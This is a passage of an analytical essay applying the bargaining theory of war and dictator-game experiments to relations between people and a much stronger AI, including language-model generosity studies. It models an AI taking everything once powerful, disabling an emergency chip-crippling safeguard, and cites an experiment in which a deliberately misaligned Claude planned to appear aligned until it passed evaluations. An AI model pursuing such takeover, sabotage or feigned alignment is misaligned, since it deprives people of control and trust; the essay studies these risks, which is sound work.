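| AI's chance of winning | Cost to the AI | Least people would accept | Most the AI would give |
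|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.002 |

In the last row, half of the 0.002 comes from people's small chance of winning, and the other half from the small cost the AI would save by not fighting. People might get even less, because Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in *Causes of War* that if one side can make a final offer, the other gets only the smallest share it would accept instead of war. An AI making the final offer could give people 30% in the first row and nothing in the other two.

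Game theory therefore still applies when the gap in power becomes extreme. As *p* approaches 1 and *c*ᴬ approaches 0, the most that people can get shrinks towards zero, and the AI's payoff approaches what it would get by taking everything. The AI's best choice under game theory gets closer to its best choice under single-agent optimization. There is no threshold at which one theory has to replace the other, though a difference of 0.002 could still matter a great deal to people.

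A tiny share could also be plenty. If the Sun's entire output were at stake, 0.002 of it would be over four million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. But an AI would hardly lose a thousandth of the Sun's output in a war against people, so in that case *c*ᴬ would be far below 0.001.

Fearon stresses that the costs in his formula are relative to what each side would gain by winning. Suppose the AI would lose 5 units of some resource by fighting a war. If everything in dispute were worth 5,000 units to the AI, *c*ᴬ would be 0.001. If it were worth only 10 units, *c*ᴬ would be 0.5, and people could keep half of what was in dispute even with no chance of winning. An AI that placed little value on what people have would therefore be easier to bargain with, however strong it was.

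### Promises that stop binding

A peaceful deal exists at every level of power, so the growth of AI power doesn't by itself explain why a war would start. Fearon makes this point about rising states. A declining state may fear what a rival will do once the rival is stronger, but the rival doesn't want a war while it is still weak. It could offer concessions now and promise more for the future, but it would have difficulty making that promise believable.

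Suppose, with made-up numbers, there are two periods and everything at stake is worth 1 in each. The AI would have a 30% chance of winning a war in the first period and a 99% chance in the second. A war in the first period would settle who gets everything in both periods and reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A war in the second period would reduce the AI's payoff by only 0.01.

If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3, and the AI can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. A peaceful deal that gave people 1.4 and the AI 0.6 would be better for both. Since people can get at most 1 in the first period, the AI would have to leave them at least 0.4 in the second. But by then it could get 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 by fighting, so it wouldn't settle for 0.6. People can therefore count on at most 0.02 in the second period. Even if the AI gave them everything in the first, they would have only 1.02,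 which is less than the 1.3 they can expect from attacking at once.

Both sides know all this in advance, and neither has made a mistake. The AI might wish it could bind itself, since it would then get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it gets from the war.

A smaller shift could make peace possible. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 50%, people could get up to 0.51 in the second period, or 1.51 in total, which is more than the 1.3 they expect from war. With these costs, peace becomes impossible once the AI's later chance of winning is above 71%.

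Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power are behind several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately, including wars to stop a rival from growing stronger, wars in which whoever strikes first has an advantage, and wars over things that would themselves make the winner stronger, such as high ground. Powell (2004) had earlier found the same pattern in models of coups and civil wars. In each case, one side couldn't hand over enough at once to satisfy the other and couldn't commit to handing over the rest later.

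Patience makes this problem worse. Baliga and Sjöström analyse a dispute that continues indefinitely, and derive a condition under which a coming shift rules out lasting peace. Suppose a war would do each side as much harm as losing everything in dispute for five periods, and the AI has a 30% chance of winning now. If both sides value the next period 95% as much as the present one, the AI's chance of winning must jump above about 83% in one period to rule out lasting peace. If they value it 99% as much, a jump to just over 40% is enough. Patience matters because the winner of a war keeps everything for good, which is worth more to a patient player, while the rising side can still offer only one period's worth at a time.

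This weakens the argument that trade will keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that gains from trade would let people and AIs avoid the trap facing a declining power and a rising one. Their claim holds while the AI can still gain from trade. Suppose instead both sides expect the AI to reach high power after 1,000 trades and then take everything. In Salib and Goldstein's model, people would get 3,000 from trading until then, compared with 5,000 from a successful surprise attack now. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could increase the danger if an AI used its earnings to grow from moderate to high power.

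In these models, the side that is losing power starts the war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will keep the peace because they gain by waiting. They add that weak but rising states have sometimes gone to war anyway, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. A rising AI would have a reason to attack early if it expected people to attack it, which is close to the defensive motive in Saklakov's formula.

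The example also assumes that people value shares in proportion to their size. They might care much more about surviving than about how much they own. If living on 2% of everything were worth 0.4 to them rather than 0.02, peace would be worth up to 1.4, and they would prefer it to a war they had a 30% chance of losing. So whether people should fight while they can depends on what the AI would leave them and whether they could live on it.

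### AI as a rising power

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks several of the usual causes of war would be especially strong between people and AIs.

Bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree about who would win a war. Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, while people think it has only a 40% chance. If war costs each side 0.1 of the total, the AI will demand at least 0.7 and people at least 0.5, which is more than there is to share. Goldstein argues that such disagreements are likely, because a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely an AI is to win a war, and neither side could learn from an earlier war between people and AIs. He also expects people to be overconfident, since many doubt that AIs could become agents at all.

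Shifts in power are another cause of conflict. AI systems improve as developers train them on more data with more computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve other AIs. Goldstein considers sudden jumps the most dangerous, because rivals can adjust their bargains as they go if power shifts gradually. States have sometimes attacked to prevent such a jump, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

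Some of the things people and AIs would most want to bargain over would themselves shift power between them. An AI would lose power by giving people control of its off switch, and gain it by winning the right to improve itself. Any compromise on self-improvement would give the AI some of the power that people fear it will use to demand more. Fearon notes that opponents can often settle an issue that is hard to divide by adding payments or drawing lots. Powell replies that the loser of the draw must still have a reason to accept the result, so the problem is again commitment.

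A war could also be hard to limit. Goldstein draws on Schelling's idea of a *focal point*, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without discussion. A coastline can mark where a war stops, and each side may spare the other's civilians in the hope that its own will be safe. AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return. Their data centres might be inside human cities, where people couldn't attack them without killing other people.

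Goldstein leaves out far stronger systems. He writes that strategic models of conflict "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the costs of fighting fall as the gap in power approaches its limit. He is right about the costs, but Fearon's formula still applies at the limit, where it implies, like the ant comparison, that the stronger side takes what it wants. The theory adds most before that limit, because people's expectations of the future can give them a reason to fight now.

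### Carrying a bargain across the shift

A slower shift would remove part of that reason. Goldstein proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and on AIs' ability to improve other AIs. Suppose the AI's chance of winning rises by only one percentage point per period, from 30% to 99%, and both sides value the next period 95% as much as the present one. Under Baliga and Sjöström's conditions, the AI could keep the peace by letting people have about 89% of everything in the first period and gradually less afterwards. People would then have no reason to attack at any stage. But they would be left with about 1% once the shift was over, so only a limit on its final size would keep them in a position to bargain.

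Setting a limit of that second kind would require a way to measure an AI's power. Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in military conflict, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AIs, to make people and AIs less likely to disagree about who would win a war. The same measurements could help enforce a limit, but if they missed an important ability, an AI could stay within the limit while its real power kept growing. AI developers would also need a way to hold one another to the limit.

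People could also try to ensure that a war would still hurt the AI after it had become stronger. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This might hurt the AI badly while doing much less harm to people, who can live without such chips. In the two-period example, suppose the system raised the AI's losses from fighting in the second period from 0.01 to 0.3. People could then get up to 0.31 in that period through peace, for a total of 1.31, slightly more than the 1.3 they expect from war. The AI's promise would be credible because breaking it would leave the AI worse off.

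The system would work only if the AI couldn't disable it, though, and the AI would have a strong reason to try. People could inspect and test the system while they were still strong, but they couldn't test it against an AI that didn't exist yet. A superintelligence might also learn to make chips somewhere else, and would then lose less by going to war.

Institutions can sometimes protect a side that has become weaker. Baliga and Sjöström describe a government that is weak now but expects to recover, so it can't convince rebels that it will honour a generous settlement. They note that constitutional protections enforced by independent courts may partly solve this problem, but that governments can overturn constitutions. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to increase their own capabilities without human oversight. They would base the penalty on how much a violation helped the AI gain power,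 since the violation might do no immediate harm. Such a law could slow the shift in power, but somebody would have to enforce it once power had shifted. If people no longer could, enforcement would depend on other AIs that had their own reasons to uphold the law.

The AI's own goals could make its promises credible without enforcement. Suppose it disliked breaking its word so much that doing so would lower its payoff by 0.3. In the example, this would work as well as the threat to its chips, and the AI couldn't escape it by growing stronger. Training an AI to care about promises might also be easier than giving it every value people hold. But that concern would have to survive any changes the AI made to itself and be large relative to what the AI could gain by breaking its promises.

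People would also need evidence that the AI had such a goal. An AI without it would have a reason to pretend, since people who believed its promise wouldn't attack while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers deliberately made a misaligned version of Claude, which reasoned that it should appear aligned until it had passed all its evaluations. People would have to judge the promises of a much more capable system before the shift, because afterwards they could do little about a mistake.

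## How the powerful treat those who cannot respond

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined creatures who live among people and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist people or make them feel their resentment, however badly they are provoked. Hume thought the laws of humanity would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but people would not owe them justice. The creatures would have no rights or property of their own, and would keep their possessions only with people's permission.

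Hume used "humanity" to mean something like compassion, and "justice" to mean mainly rules about property and promises. He thought people keep these rules because they are useful. Two farmers who respect each other's fields both save the expense of guarding their own. A farmer whose neighbour could never touch his crops would gain nothing from such a rule, so on Hume's view it would never arise between them.

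Hume's creatures are agents but not strategic players, so how people treat them depends on how much compassion counts in people's own payoffs.

His own examples suggest that compassion is unreliable. He thought animals were already in this position. He wrote that Europeans in the Americas had imagined the Indians were too, and had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He also wrote that men in many countries held women in a similar subjection, though he thought women could usually break up the men's alliance by charm and skilful persuasion. Those methods work only on someone who wants company or affection, and a misaligned superintelligence might want neither.

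### Justice between unequals

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) builds a theory on the idea that justice has to be useful to those who practise it. Gauthier was a contractarian, meaning he thought moral rules bind us because self-interested people would agree to them, each expecting to gain if everyone complied. Suppose one person can produce 60 alone and another 10, but together they can produce 100, so cooperation adds 30. Gauthier's rule for dividing the gain asks each side to give up the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so each gets 15 and they end up with 75 and 25.

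Now suppose the stronger person can produce 90 alone and the joint total is still 100. Cooperation adds nothing, so the weaker person has only the original 10. Gauthier protects that 10 with a separate rule, adapted from John Locke, which forbids people to make themselves better off by making someone else worse off. But he argues that rational people accept this rule because they expect to cooperate afterwards, and the stronger person here expects to gain nothing from cooperation. Gauthier himself wrote that among unequals, one side may benefit most by coercing the other, and that under his theory it would have no reason to refrain. He also accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people with severe congenital disabilities.

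The philosopher Allen Buchanan objected in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990) that this misidentifies the source of people's claims. In theories like Gauthier's, people have claims because they can contribute or do damage. In what Buchanan calls subject-centred theories, they have claims because of what they are, for instance beings with needs and lives of their own. He also pointed out that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how a society organizes its work. A person who can't read may be productive on a farm but not as a clerk. The choice of how to organize work can therefore be unjust, because it helps decide who is able to contribute. By that reasoning, people who could no longer contribute because AIs had rebuilt the economy around machines would keep whatever claims they had before.

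Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that social contract theories conflate the question of who draws up the principles of justice with the question of whom they are for. If the people drawing them up are rough equals bargaining for their own benefit, anyone too weak to take part is left to charity. Nussbaum holds instead that each person's dignity entitles them to a minimum set of capabilities, such as bodily health and freedom of movement, regardless of what they could win by bargaining.

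A contractarian can reply that this gives the strong no reason to comply. Gauthier wanted a morality that would persuade someone who didn't already care about other people, and he was willing to leave the powerless outside it. Buchanan and Nussbaum include the powerless, but their arguments will persuade only an agent that cares about justice. They disagree with Gauthier about whether a superintelligence that destroyed humanity would be acting unjustly. None of the three theories implies that an agent that neither needed people nor cared about justice would refrain from destroying them.

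### Removing the veto

Two experiments show what people do when the other side can't respond. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, the money is divided that way, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who cared only about money and expected this would offer the smallest amount possible.

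Most people don't play that way. Werner Güth and two students ran the first ultimatum game experiment and published the results in 1982. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers offer around 40–50% of the money on average, and that an equal split is the most common offer. Responders almost always accept such offers, but hardly ever accept less than 20%. Because responders refuse low offers so often, a proposer earns the most by offering about 40% or half, so a generous offer could come from kindness or self-interest.

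The *dictator game* removes the recipient's veto. One person divides the money, and the other must accept the division. Nothing the recipient does can affect the dictator's payoff, so the dictator faces a single-agent choice. Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, remark that one could argue it is not a game at all.

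In dictator experiments, people give away an average of about 28% of the money, according to Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis. They would give nothing if they shared only for strategic reasons. *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior* gives typical figures of about 40% for the ultimatum game, where the recipient can veto the offer, and 30% for the dictator game. On those figures, removing the veto reduces the offer by about a quarter.

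Dictators' gifts also change for reasons unrelated to the recipient's power. In *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, dictators normally gave about 27% of their tokens, but those whose budget had just doubled through luck gave about 37%. Proposers in the ultimatum game became more selfish after the same luck.

Economists often model such giving by supposing that people suffer a psychological cost when they fall short of a norm. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, set out a version in which the cost grows with the square of the shortfall. Take a dictator with 100 units who thinks half would be fair and gives *c*. The payoff is

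100 − *c* − *γ*(50 − *c*)²

where *γ* is the strength of the dictator's wish to follow the norm. The best gift is 50 − 1/(2*γ*), or nothing if that number is negative. With made-up values, a *γ* of 0.05 leads to a gift of 40 and a *γ* of 0.025 to a gift of 30, close to the usual average. At 0.01 or below the gift is zero. A dictator can therefore care about the norm a little and still give nothing.

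The value of *γ* at which the dictator starts giving depends on how much the dictator gives up for each unit the recipient gets. If giving a unit meant giving up only a thousandth of one, the dictator would give at any *γ* above 0.00001. This is why Christiano and Soares argued over exactly how little a superintelligence would lose by sparing people.

### Little power and no power

Experimenters can also weaken the veto without removing it. In the *delta game*, which Ramzi Suleiman introduced in 1996, a refusal multiplies both sides' amounts by a number called delta (unrelated to the discount factor). If delta is 0, a refusal leaves both with nothing, as in the ultimatum game, and if it is 1, a refusal changes nothing, as in the dictator game. If delta is 0.9, a refusal costs each side 10% of what it would have received.

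With delta at 0.9, a person dividing 100 chips who offers nothing gets at least 90, even if the recipient refuses. A person who offers more than 10 gets less than 90, even if the recipient accepts. Fear of refusal therefore can't explain offers above 10, because they earn less than an offer of zero no matter what the recipient does.

Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf compared a delta of 0 with a delta of 0.9 among students at Leiden University. Each student first made nine choices between ways of giving points to themselves and a stranger, such as 500 each, 560 for themselves and 300 for the stranger, or 500 and 100. The researchers called students *prosocial* if they mostly chose equality, and *proself* if they mostly chose the most points for themselves or the biggest lead over the stranger. The table gives the average number of chips, out of 100, offered by the 160 students they could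 classify.

| | Full veto (delta 0) | Weak veto (delta 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Proself students** | 45.8 | 31.7 |
| **Prosocial students** | 48.4 | 44.8 |

Only the proself students cut their offers significantly when the veto was weak. They expected the recipients to be unhappy, rating their likely satisfaction at 3.15 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.13 when the veto was strong. Even these reduced offers were about three times as large as fear of a refusal could justify.

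In a companion experiment at Maastricht University, refusal always left both sides with nothing, but each chip was worth twice as much to the person dividing them as to the recipient. Proself students offered 57.9 chips if the recipient knew this and 43.5 if the recipient didn't. Prosocial students offered 59.1 and 55.6, a difference that could be due to chance. A recipient who can't tell that a division is unfair has no reason to refuse it, so ignorance can make a veto ineffective, just as weakness can. People dealing with a superintelligence might be too weak to make refusal matter and might also not understand what it was taking.

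In *Less power or powerless?*, Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008) used a modified ultimatum game to vary how much harm a recipient could do by refusing, down to none. As the balance of power shifted towards the people dividing the money, they lowered their offers. But when recipients were completely powerless, offers went up again, contrary to what one might expect from the results above.

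Handgraaf and colleagues attribute the increase to a change in how people saw the situation. A recipient with no power at all made the person deciding feel a social responsibility. In the formula for the norm, this would be a rise in *γ*. If removing the recipient's last bit of veto power raised *γ* from 0.025 to 0.05, the recipient's share would rise from 30 to 40.

The recipients did not expect this. They preferred more power to less and expected to do better with it, especially when the alternative was none. An earlier experiment by van Dijk and Vermunt supports the explanation. *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* reports that dictators in that experiment felt more strongly than proposers in an ultimatum game that they ought to share the money fairly.

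People offer more to recipients with no veto than to those with a weak one. This is consistent with dictators giving less on average than ultimatum proposers, whose recipients have a full veto. Both findings would hold if, for example, people offered 45 to someone with a full veto, 25 to someone with a weak one and 35 to someone with none.

Later evidence for the increase is mixed. In *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining*, Van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues (2016) told 156 students that another participant had given up the chance to divide 20 chips and had trusted them to divide 60 instead. On average, the students gave the other person 27.8 chips when that person had a full veto, 25.4 when a refusal would halve both amounts, and 27.7 when there was no veto. The lower middle figure fits the increase, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students facing no veto reported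 caring less about avoiding a refusal than those facing a full veto, but gave almost exactly as much.

In a separate experiment, 84 students in the other role guessed how much they would get back. Those with a full veto expected 24.0 chips, while those without one expected 16.4, underestimating what they would receive by about 11 chips. However, the students dividing the chips may have been repaying trust rather than responding to weakness, because the other person had apparently taken a risk on them. In Gordon and Puurtinen's Finnish groups, offers did not recover when responders had no way to reject, and these responders got about as little as those whose attempts to reject almost always failed.

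### Power that never quite reaches zero

Two other experiments changed the balance of power but always let the recipient refuse. In *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014) had pairs of students in Zurich share a tedious job of 300 simple additions over the internet. If the responder refused the proposer's division, the pair had to do 600 instead. The experimenters varied who would suffer more from a refusal. In the version with a weak responder, a proposer might offer to do 30 additions and leave 270 to the responder. If the responder refused, the proposer would have to do 270 and the responder 330, so the responder could punish the proposer only by doing 60 more.

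Proposers made the offers most favourable to themselves more often when the responder was weak than when they were weak themselves. But power made no difference to how much money participants gave to the Red Cross. Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that people's concern for others may stay the same while the way they bargain changes with what the other side can do.

In *Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions* (Lois and Riedl, 2022), pairs of adults in Britain jointly earned 100 units by counting zeros in tables of numbers, then bargained over them. If they failed to agree, each received a fixed fallback payment. Proposers with a fallback of 60, against their partner's 10, kept 8.5 units more than proposers in pairs where both sides had 35. Proposers with the weaker fallback did not keep significantly less than those in equal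 pairs. Responders with a fallback of 10 were willing to accept 12.7 units less than those with 35.

Powerful participants also came to see a larger share for themselves as fair. Lois and Riedl argue that people in a strong position take more and then adjust their idea of fairness to match. To test this, they ran another experiment in which a computer bargained for participants, so that they had no selfish behaviour of their own to justify.

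These results all agree with the first half of Handgraaf and colleagues' finding, that people offer less as the other side's ability to hurt them shrinks. They differ on whether power also changes what people care about. Ciampaglia and colleagues found no change, but they measured gifts to a charity, which may reveal little about what people feel they owe a bargaining partner. Lois and Riedl found a change in the powerful person's favour.

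Neither experiment tests the second half, because every recipient had some power. Ciampaglia and colleagues also kept participants anonymous, even from the experimenters, to prevent informal norms from restraining the powerful. If people feel responsible for the powerless only when someone might be watching, offers might not rise when participants are anonymous.

If the increase is real, having a little power can be worse than having none. The formula for defensive harm gave a similar result for people who are easy to defeat but still dangerous, but the mechanism here is different, because a recipient who can take 10% of someone's chips poses little danger. People seem to treat someone with a weak veto as an opponent they can beat, and someone with no veto as someone they are responsible for.

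### Language models as dictators

Researchers have recently run the same experiments on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They usually describe the rules in a prompt and ask for a number. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a prompt in which the model has a certain number of dollars and may transfer any of them to another anonymous participant. In some versions the model is told to give only its answer, and in others to reason step by step first.

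Language models tend to be generous in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse the split. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared the choices of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models with data from human players. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen all gave away significantly more than people did. In the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer, only Qwen offered significantly more than people did.

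People offer about ten percentage points less when the recipient cannot refuse. If GPT and DeepSeek offered roughly what people offer when the recipient can refuse, and more than people offer when the recipient cannot, their offers must fall by less. This evidence is indirect, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist. A better test would compare each model's offers in the two games directly, using prompts that differ only in whether the recipient can refuse.

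Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. As the dictator in a dictator game, the model gave away 46.4% of the money on average. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described the decision-maker as generous, and 22.1% when one word was changed to describe the decision-maker as selfish.

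They then compared the model's internal activity under the two prompts, using a tool that breaks it down into *features*, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. They selected the 2,048 features that differed most. When they ran the selfish prompt but replaced the activity of these features with values recorded under the generous one, the model gave more, and the reverse swap made it give less.

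Zhang and colleagues built a single adjustment from these features that they could add to the model's activity or subtract from it. Adding it moved gifts towards an equal split and subtracting it moved them towards zero, even though the prompt didn't mention generosity or selfishness. It had similar effects in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse. In a game about trusting a stranger with money, the model normally invested 16.4% of its funds, compared with 43.2% when the adjustment was added and 2.8% when it was subtracted. The adjustment made almost no difference to the model's answers to three number puzzles, so it wasn't simply making all the model's numbers larger or smaller.

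The model's offers therefore depend on something internal that researchers can strengthen or weaken, and that operates whether or not the recipient has a veto. Context can easily change it too. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models divide sums of $5 to $15. Models that reason before answering gave more when researchers induced sadness in them than in neutral conditions, as people do. Models that don't reason first responded less consistently.

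The effect of better reasoning on giving is less clear. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compares models with and without explicit reasoning across six games, including both of these, and finds that the reasoning models generally cooperate less. But in the model that Zhang and colleagues studied, most of the features related to fairness were more active in tasks requiring deliberate, multistep reasoning. If both findings hold up, whether more reasoning makes a model more generous or more selfish depends on what the model has learned to reason about.

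### From experiments to a superintelligence

In dictator experiments, people who have complete control often share anyway. A power gap determines who makes the decision, but that agent could still choose to share. So being unable to do anything to a powerful agent doesn't imply getting nothing from it, even though the comparison with ants might suggest that it does.

Human dictators' choices probably depend on things a superintelligence might lack. They grew up with a strong norm of dividing things equally, and their recipients are usually people much like themselves. They also have little to lose. The 60 chips in the Leiden experiment were worth six euros, and someone who gives a stranger a quarter of ten dollars in a laboratory won't usually give away a quarter of their savings. People's treatment of farm animals is probably a better guide to how they behave when the powerless are very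 different from them and kindness requires giving up a lot.

Language models are AIs, and they give even more than people do, but this is limited evidence of a tendency to share because the money in these experiments is imaginary and a model loses nothing by giving it away. The ultimatum and dictator games are also among the best-known experiments in economics, so a model trained on a large part of the internet has been trained on many descriptions of them. It may have learned that half is the expected answer without having any wider tendency to share. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility. Their adjustment worked in several games, which is evidence against the model having learned a separate answer for each one, but all of those games are standard experiments too.

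Some of this generosity could survive in more capable systems. Developers train models on human writing and then train them further to behave well, and both stages could produce real concern for people. The same results suggest this concern is easy to remove, because one word in a prompt cut the model's gifts by more than half. Training a system to win contracts or defeat rivals might have the same effect without anyone intending it.

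An average is also a poor guide when there may be only one dictator. Suppose a third of all dictators give nothing and the others give 42%, for an average of 28%. A population that met thousands of these dictators would get about 28% overall, but if it met only one, it would have a one in three chance of getting nothing.
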